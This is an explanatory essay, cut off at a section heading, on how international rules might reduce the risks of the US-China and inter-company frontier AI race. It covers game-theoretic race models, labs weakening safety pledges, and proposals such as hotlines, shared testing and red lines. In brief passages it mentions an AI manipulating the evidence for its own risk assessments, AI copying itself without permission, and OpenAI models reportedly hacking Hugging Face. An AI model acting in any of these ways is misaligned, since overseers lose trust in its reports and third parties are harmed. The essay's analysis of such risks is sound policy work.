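# International rules for AI development as a way to reduce the risks of an AI race

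## What is the AI race, and what would international rules apply to?

The AI race is the competition among technology companies, and between the United States and China, to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. They compete over frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. International rules for AI development would be agreements across borders on how that work may proceed. Most people who propose them hope to reduce race-driven risk, the part of the danger from AI that exists because developers or states compete to be first. As of December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI development exists, so arguments about such limits rest on proposals, formal models, older treaties and some recent diplomacy, which vary greatly in strength as evidence.

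### Who is racing, and for what

American companies are in the lead. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many standard tests, beating the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The October issue listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). All four make open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

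The US and Chinese governments are also in the race. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The pressures on firms competing with each other differ from those on states. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win.

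Money is the plainest prize. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and they add that whoever gets there first may gain new markets, a say over technical standards, and military advantage. Some of the racers also want to be first to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so official statements are easy to misread.)

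Researchers disagree about how much being first would matter. One argument is that a lead of a few months could widen into dominance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces stronger AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this would be true only if military capability jumped suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual rise, and if the new system could defeat nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so those racing to build one are acting on a belief about what it would give them.

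It is also unclear whether China's government shares that belief. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo described China's leading developers as civilian firms with little or no link to the military, and warned that talk of an arms race could bring one about. As evidence on the other side, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan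 is weak evidence of a state's intentions, though a state could also hide them. Companies are clearly racing, but it is much less clear whether both governments are racing toward the same goal.

### How companies build frontier AI

Building a frontier model starts with chips. US firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and factories in Taiwan produce the most advanced ones. So few companies can do this work that a government can restrict the supply. Triolo recounts how the United States in April 2025 banned exports even of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy earlier limits. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that Washington has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

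Developers put the chips in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. Chips, data centres and electricity together make up compute, the physical means of training and running AI. By Epoch AI's count, which Bogaart and colleagues report, 72% of the world's AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An agreement between these two countries alone would cover roughly four fifths of the hardware, although the count is based on where chips are delivered, and companies can rent chips abroad. The amount of new capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months.

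The training run comes next. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. At first they are random and the model's output is gibberish. Software shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what follows with the actual text, adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. If all eight billion people alive did one operation every second, without sleeping, they would need about 400 million years to finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

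Because developers can count FLOP, lawmakers can write a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report the run or test the model. But a fixed threshold would let increasingly capable systems through over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run these algorithms will let people build even superintelligence on widely available hardware. Models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips already match the frontier's performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

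After the main training run, developers refine the model for particular tasks in a stage called post-training. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and software rewards the attempts that score well. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains come increasingly from this stage. A threshold that counts only the main run would therefore miss part of what makes a model capable.

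Running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes chips. The first user is often the company that built the model. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would not cover this in-house use.

A developer can keep a model's weights private and give customers access through an interface it controls (a closed model), or it can publish the weights (an open-weight model). This choice affects which safeguards are possible. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) explains that developers now combine safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less harm. Once a company has published the weights, it can't monitor every user or take the model back, so the decision to publish is the last point at which a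 rule could be effective.

### How far apart the racers are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The leading model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so on this measure the leading Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the leading American one.

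Other measures show a wider gap. An Epoch AI analysis from May found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers somewhat older open models and gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

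These figures support the conclusion that abilities only a few closed developers have today tend to reach anyone with enough hardware within about half a year. In a sandbox test described by Bogaart and colleagues, for example, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The figures don't measure the distance between the United States and China, because they compare models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. An American company could be further ahead in-house than its products suggest, and a Chinese company could also be holding back a stronger model. The lag between release dates also doesn't measure how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped, or if the follower's supply of chips ran out.

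### The prisoner's dilemma, and whether it fits

Many of the people in the AI race say that it is dangerous. The usual explanation for why they continue is the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment from the 1950s. Police hold two partners in crime in separate rooms. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both serve longer than if both had kept silent.

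Two countries can end up in an AI race even if each would prefer that both held back. Each would win by racing if its rival held back and lose by holding back if its rival raced, so racing looks better whatever the rival does. In a model of this kind by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less weight to reducing risk. They can get stuck at the faster pace because neither can slow down alone without losing out, though both would gain by slowing down together.

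The trap depends on both the fear of holding back alone and the temptation to race even when the other side has stopped. Several writers accept the fear but doubt the temptation. If winning the race carries a serious chance of killing or disempowering everybody, including the winner, then a country that trusted its rival to stop would want to stop too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, uses the older name, stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each would prefer that to catching a rabbit alone, but a hunter who expects the other to leave is better off going for the rabbit. In the essay's model, the AI race becomes a stag hunt once disaster is likely enough, or bad enough compared with the benefits of winning.

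Roussel and colleagues support both views with a model that has four possible situations. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race. In the second, both would rather pause together than race, but a lack of trust can stop them. In the third, both pause of their own accord. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

What an agreement would have to do depends on which game describes the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it is sure the other will comply, so the agreement mainly needs verification, the methods by which one party gains confidence that another is complying. Theory cannot settle which game applies, because that depends on how leaders weigh disaster against defeat, which nobody has measured. Roussel and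 colleagues, for example, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. Treating each country as a single player is a further simplification. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer what their firms do, which fits poorly with a race in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also competing with one another.

### What kinds of rules there could be

Rules differ in how firmly they bind. A binding treaty creates duties under international law. It usually takes years to negotiate and needs domestic approval, and because there is no world police, the other parties have to enforce it themselves. In a political declaration, governments state shared intentions without taking on legal duties, so they can sign it quickly but also ignore it with few consequences. A bilateral understanding needs only two governments and may be just a few sentences issued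 after a summit. Any agreement from the 2026 talks between the United States and China would probably start this way. Agreements between governments do not bind developers directly, so each government has to turn its promise into domestic law or orders. A company pledge skips that step because the developer makes the promise itself, but the developer can usually withdraw it when a competitor pulls ahead.

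Rules also differ in what they require. The mildest only require developers or states to tell one another about large training runs, accidents or worrying test results. Others set standards, such as tests a model must pass before release or protection for its weights against theft. Pacing goes further and slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it, perhaps through a cap on training compute that rises by a fixed amount each year. A halt, or pause, stops work that makes frontier AI more capable, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research group, has called for both kinds of halt. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Its statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will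 be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

Any of these demands can be made in any of these forms. A treaty might require only that countries share information, and two leaders could in principle agree informally to a halt. Some proposals also include an institution to carry out the agreement. Rendall and colleagues list an international agency to regulate superintelligence, and a worldwide monopoly on advanced research along the lines of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They think joint research on safety might succeed even if everything more ambitious fails. Stricter demands create a need for inspection that exchanging information hardly does. A country that halts while its rival secretly continues could lose a great deal, so it will want to inspect the rival's data centres and will have to let the rival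 inspect its own.

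## How does racing raise the risk, and which causes could rules reduce?

Even a careful developer with no rivals could misjudge its own system, so frontier AI would carry some danger without a race. Racing adds to the danger mainly through aggravating factors, features of the race that make a disaster more likely without directly causing it. There are at least six: time pressure, secrecy, the belief that the winner takes all, a growing number of competitors, AI that speeds up AI research, and the temptation to steal from or attack a rival who is about to win. Rules could reduce some of these factors a lot and others very little.

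### Time pressure

Safety work takes time, so a developer in a race loses part of its lead by doing it. Some tests are slow by nature. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to help judge the biological risks from its models, and reported that more powerful models are available before the results of such studies come in.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this trade-off. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e*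 = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader avoids disaster multiplied by the value of a rival's success. So the follower doesn't undercut the leader as long as

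*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*.

Equivalently, *s* is at most *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader in this model would much prefer to be careful, but if it chose full safety when enmity is 1, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.7. The leader therefore cuts precautions until the follower would no longer gain by overtaking.

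Armstrong and colleagues did not put a safety rule into their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose neither team may go below a safety of 0.8. A follower that is 0.3 behind could beat a leader at full safety only by going below 0.7, which the rule forbids. The leader can therefore keep full safety and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to zero, although the rule would allow a chance of 20%. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader could keep a safety of about 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster would be about 10%, compared with 90% at maximum enmity without the rule. If the teams were level, both would go down to the minimum and the chance would be 20%.

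The follower can benefit too. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the rule raises the follower's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.5, because it is better off if its rival succeeds than if there is a disaster. But it could get almost 0.7 by secretly breaking the rule and winning. The extension therefore supports a minimum standard only if each side can check that the other is complying.

It also assumes that an inspector could measure safety, which nobody can do yet. Anthropic wrote that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It said these results no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but don't show that the risk is high either. A real rule would have to require things that people can observe, such as a minimum period for outside testing or a written safety case that an independent body must accept. Such a rule would remove the reward for hurrying,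 but it would not tell developers how to make a very capable system safe, and they may not know how even with plenty of time.

### Secrecy and uncertainty about the rival

A developer that can't see what its rival is doing may overestimate the rival and take unnecessary risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein's statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. It also describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961, the US learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40.

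Better information came too late to stop the American missile buildup or the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, and the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

Rules against secrecy could require each side to announce large training runs, share test results or admit inspectors. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this openness often makes a race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

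| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result, so it has little reason to try. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams may find that they are nearly level, so that a small cut in safety is enough to win. But the paper also finds that this full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, if enmity between teams is low and cutting corners makes a big difference to speed.

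Emery-Xu and colleagues found another exception by adding luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest score always wins. In their version, a higher score improves a team's odds by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness". When decisiveness is zero, the race is a coin toss. When it is 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and as it grows further, the higher score becomes almost certain to win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises a team's chance of winning by more.

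Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a less decisive race, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because weak teams see that they are far behind and stop taking risks, while close rivals gain too little from cutting corners. In a very decisive race, public knowledge is more dangerous. Under one set of assumptions about enmity and capability, it becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, but nobody knows how to measure the decisiveness of the AI race. States may think a race is decisive when they expect fast and certain progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent more and worried less about safety.

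The paper matches four historical cases to the model, one for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. For example, after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans rushed to respond and had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

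The leading American AI companies publish scores on the same tests and are only a few points apart, so their race looks more like the full-information case. Telling them more about each other could make them hurry. Governments that can't see inside each other's projects are in a situation closer to the missile gap, when the truth might have calmed people down. Disclosure is probably safest when combined with a minimum safety standard. In the extended model, a minimum safety level of 0.8 keeps the chance of disaster at or below 20%, however close the rivals are.

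Even with international rules, governments would still misread each other. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one government considers a reasonable hedge can look like aggression to another, and that even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts and scientists interpret the same uncertainty differently.

### The belief that the winner takes all

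The more a team thinks it would lose by coming second, the more risk it will accept. Enmity measures this perceived loss, which Emery-Xu and colleagues trace to old rivalry and the size of the prize. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. When the prize is small, such as a slightly better fighter jet, even bitter rivals don't abandon safety to be first.

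The belief affects conduct whether or not it is true, so it can also affect companies that never expect to rule anything. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, published an open letter to former colleagues on 1 December 2026. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Zarkesh, Anthropic believes it must lead because only it will take the right precautions, and this belief has sped up the race. In the model, a developer that expects disaster if anyone else wins has an enmity near 1, which harms safety most when rivals are close. This is one former employee's reading of the company, but the logic would apply to any developer or government that thought the same of itself.

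Rules could make losing the race less frightening. States could promise to share the economic benefits or limit military uses. They could also share discoveries and run joint projects, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest as ways to reduce enmity. *The IAEA Solution*, a formal model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, whether the bargain works depends on how far the leader is ahead.

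If being first really did bring lasting dominance, no promise could remove the fear. The winner would be strong enough to break it.

### More competitors as knowledge spreads

The table above also shows that when teams know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own project dangerous. When capabilities are public, more teams also make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. However, extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and ability matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that can take precautions and still win.

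The model understates the danger of a crowded race in one respect, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, while real developers can cause harm even when they are losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues analyzed a version with two states where the loser's tests are also dangerous, and found that both states then spend less on safety. Each bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, because the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

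Rules could limit the number of competitors by requiring better protection of model weights, restricting the release of the most dangerous open-weight models, controlling the sale of chips, or encouraging projects to merge. They would do less to limit the spread of ideas through publications and people who change jobs. Such rules also have a drawback that is not included in the models. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told the news site Axios that it is also a risk if a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everybody (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

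### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement can quickly widen a small lead, which makes the race more decisive. It also shortens the time between model generations, so safety testers have less time to work and may have to rely on AI to do the testing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, Anthropic expects that AI could at some point do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments. It advises developers to consider whether the AI may have manipulated the evidence.

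A rule could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, to test models before using them in-house, or to limit the compute they use for automated research. Each requires defining the point at which automated research becomes dangerous, and Anthropic's attempt shows how hard that is. Under its policy, the threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. At double speed, two years' progress would take one year. If more compute and better algorithms together made training nine times as effective in a normal year, a year at double speed would make it 81 times as effective.

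The company has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if automation only offset a slowdown from other causes, and admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A government inspector would have the same difficulty and less access to the facts. Of the six factors, this is probably the hardest to regulate, because the work happens inside companies and better algorithms don't require new buildings that a rival could see.

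### Theft, sabotage and attack

A rival that is about to lose may try to steal the leader's AI model. Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to work that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. The threat of theft also gives the leader less reason to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis of an AI race, the size of the lead limits how many precautions the leader can take without losing it. If a spy could erase the lead overnight, the leader could take hardly any.

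The rival might also sabotage the project or bomb its data centres. A state that expects another to become permanently stronger has a reason to attack while it still can. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a model of weapons programmes in which the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than whether a programme exists. If this also holds for AI, the risk of attack would be highest when the project seems close to success.

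Common security standards could make theft harder, and states could promise not to attack one another's data centres and set up hotlines for accidents that look like sabotage. But standards can only require protection that is feasible, and protection against top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers is "currently not possible", according to a report by RAND, an American research institute, cited by Anthropic. States would also be tempted to steal or sabotage for as long as a lead seemed decisive. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could hold racers back.

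The six factors call for different rules, and none of the rules removes a factor completely.

| Aggravating factor | Rule that could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | The same minimum tests and testing periods for all | Safety problems that more time may not solve |
| Secrecy | Notification, shared test results, inspection | Misreading, and harder racing between close rivals |
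| Belief that the winner takes all | Shared benefits, limits on military use | Doubt that a dominant winner would keep its promises |
| More competitors | Protection of weights, limits on open release, chip controls | The spread of ideas, and power in fewer hands |
| AI speeding up AI research | Reporting and limits on automated research | In-house work that outsiders can hardly see |
| Theft, sabotage and attack | Security standards, promises not to attack, hotlines | The wish to stop a rival who is about to win |

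### Have developers loosened safety because of competitors?

Teams in the models cut corners because the modellers gave them a reason to, so the models don't show whether real companies do the same. There is some evidence from 2025 and 2026 that they do.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week by 2025. One current tester called the change reckless. The newspapers linked the shorter testing times to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, but that explanation comes from reporters and unnamed insiders. Better tools could also explain part of the change. In the same month OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had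 built automated tests to keep up.

That statement appeared in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company handles severe risks. The update also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause is direct evidence that OpenAI planned to let its standards depend partly on those of its rivals, but it doesn't show that the company had lowered them.

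Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. The original 2023 version set out capability levels and the protections each would require. As Futurism describes it, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone because of a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

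This is the best evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because the company's formal policy gives competition as a reason for the change. Anthropic's post explaining the change also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could build alone. The policy acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was responding partly to a race it expected to get worse. In April, Anthropic made explicit that it is still free to pause.

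In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits, and that some cited what competitors might do. Axios noted that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of the seven outside reviewers who graded the companies share its concerns. But the companies' policies are published, so anyone can compare them.

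There is also evidence of restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its model Mythos for four months for safety reasons, as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace a month earlier. A company under pressure can evidently still choose to wait, at least if it thinks the delay won't hurt it too much.

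This evidence doesn't show how much competition has reduced safety. Companies have an interest in blaming rivals, because that sounds better than wanting revenue sooner, and a company with no rivals might also tire of slow tests and vague thresholds. To isolate the effect of the race, researchers would need to compare similar developers under different pressure, or the same developer before and after a rule that bound everyone, but no such comparison exists. Competition probably contributed to Anthropic's change and OpenAI's clause, but its role in the shorter testing is much less certain.

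Two commitments in Anthropic's policy suggest what might reverse the effect. In an appendix, the company commits to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, much as the leader's safety in the race model shrinks with *D*. Anthropic also commits to match or exceed its competitors' safeguards, and to delay its own models for as long as that takes, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk. An agreement that gave developers reliable evidence about one another's safeguards could therefore bring this second commitment into force.

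## What could states agree on while AI development continues?

Governments could give one another reliable evidence about safeguards without stopping anyone's work. Proposals for doing this range from a duty to report accidents to a single laboratory for the whole world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) goes further than any of these and proposes a halt that would prohibit research leading toward superintelligence.

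Suppose an American company is halfway through training a model when its testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. A Chinese company is about six months behind. Without an agreement, the American company doesn't have to tell anyone abroad. It may carry on training, the US government may want the ability for itself, and China may find out from a leak, a spy or an attack.

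### Reporting serious incidents

The least demanding commitment states could make is to tell each other when something has gone badly wrong. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes an "AI red phone" for Washington and Beijing to share urgent safety concerns, though it acknowledges that earlier hotlines between them have a mixed record. The think tank wanted American officials to open the talks planned for September 2026 with a technical briefing on the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Washington had reportedly suggested a weaker arrangement in which AI companies in both countries would police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

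Triolo and Qian, in *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, recommend a permanent body in which American and Chinese experts would discuss AI safety, biological risks and supply chains before disputes became crises. By design, the board would let the two countries keep competing.

Two governments can start a hotline on their own, but each can share only what it knows. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore proposes requiring companies to report harm from AI and giving citizens a way to report it too. Reporting reduces secrecy and makes one side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but it doesn't give anyone more time for safety work.

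In the power-station case, Washington might not call Beijing, because the model has not yet harmed anyone and a duty to report incidents would apply only once it escaped or someone used it. This is why the Center for American Progress also wants the two countries to define a "genuine security threat", a phrase Chinese state television used in setting out terms for the talks. If the definition covered abilities found in testing, Washington would have to call Beijing, which could then start securing its power stations. But both companies would keep training, and Beijing would learn how far ahead the American company was, which could make Chinese developers hurry.

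### Shared tests, standards and safety research

Countries could also agree on which tests a model must pass and accept one another's results. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, have already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the most intrusive tests need security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other governments would then have to trust its findings. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States and China write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability, and that national institutes work together on the risks of automated AI research.

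Any country could adopt such standards, but they do little about the race unless every country with a leading developer takes part. Trade could be an incentive to take part. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries. To get a certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

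A common testing period would ease time pressure, because no company could get ahead by skipping it. But the tests themselves are not fully dependable. Rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and the British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Safety research may be easier to agree on, since no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing can be worthwhile even if only one side does it. If American companies published their methods for controlling AI, Chinese developers could build them into their open-weight models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a joint safety project with its own compute, leading experts, and access to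 models by agreement with the companies.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, however. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give the example of a method that achieves the same performance while relying less on parts nobody understands. Developers could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful. Somebody would have to check such results before sharing them.

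In the power-station case, the American institute would repeat the company's test and send the result abroad. A Chinese institute would run the same test on the Chinese model. If the standard required safeguards before release, the American company could not sell its model until the safeguards were in place. But unless the standard also covered training and in-house use, the company could still finish training the model and use it to speed up its own research.

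### Bans on particular uses and behaviours

On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent politicians and scientists signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong enforcement and an independent body to carry out the agreement. As of December 2026, governments have not reached a global agreement of this kind.

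The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments but offers examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance or designing biological weapons. Others concern what an AI system does, such as copying itself without permission. A ban on a use binds the user, while a ban on a behaviour obliges the developer to ensure the system never does it, even if asked. This second obligation is demanding because developers cannot foresee every situation in which a model might do harm.

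Which countries need to join depends on the ban. The nuclear powers could agree among themselves to keep AI out of launch decisions, as the United States and China have already done. A ban on designing biological weapons with AI would need almost every country to join, because people anywhere can run an open-weight model. Bans on military uses could weaken the belief that the winner of an AI race takes all, because they would rule out some of what a winner might do with its lead. But companies could still race to build anything the bans did not cover.

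A ban on attacking power stations with AI would change little at first in the imagined case. The model has the ability but has not used it, so nobody has broken the rule, and the US government could keep the ability in reserve. A ban on the behaviour would require the company to show that its model refuses requests to carry out such attacks. Six months later, the Chinese company might publish the weights of an equally capable model, and users could remove its safeguards. The ban would also have to cover publication to prevent this.

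### A compute threshold with audits

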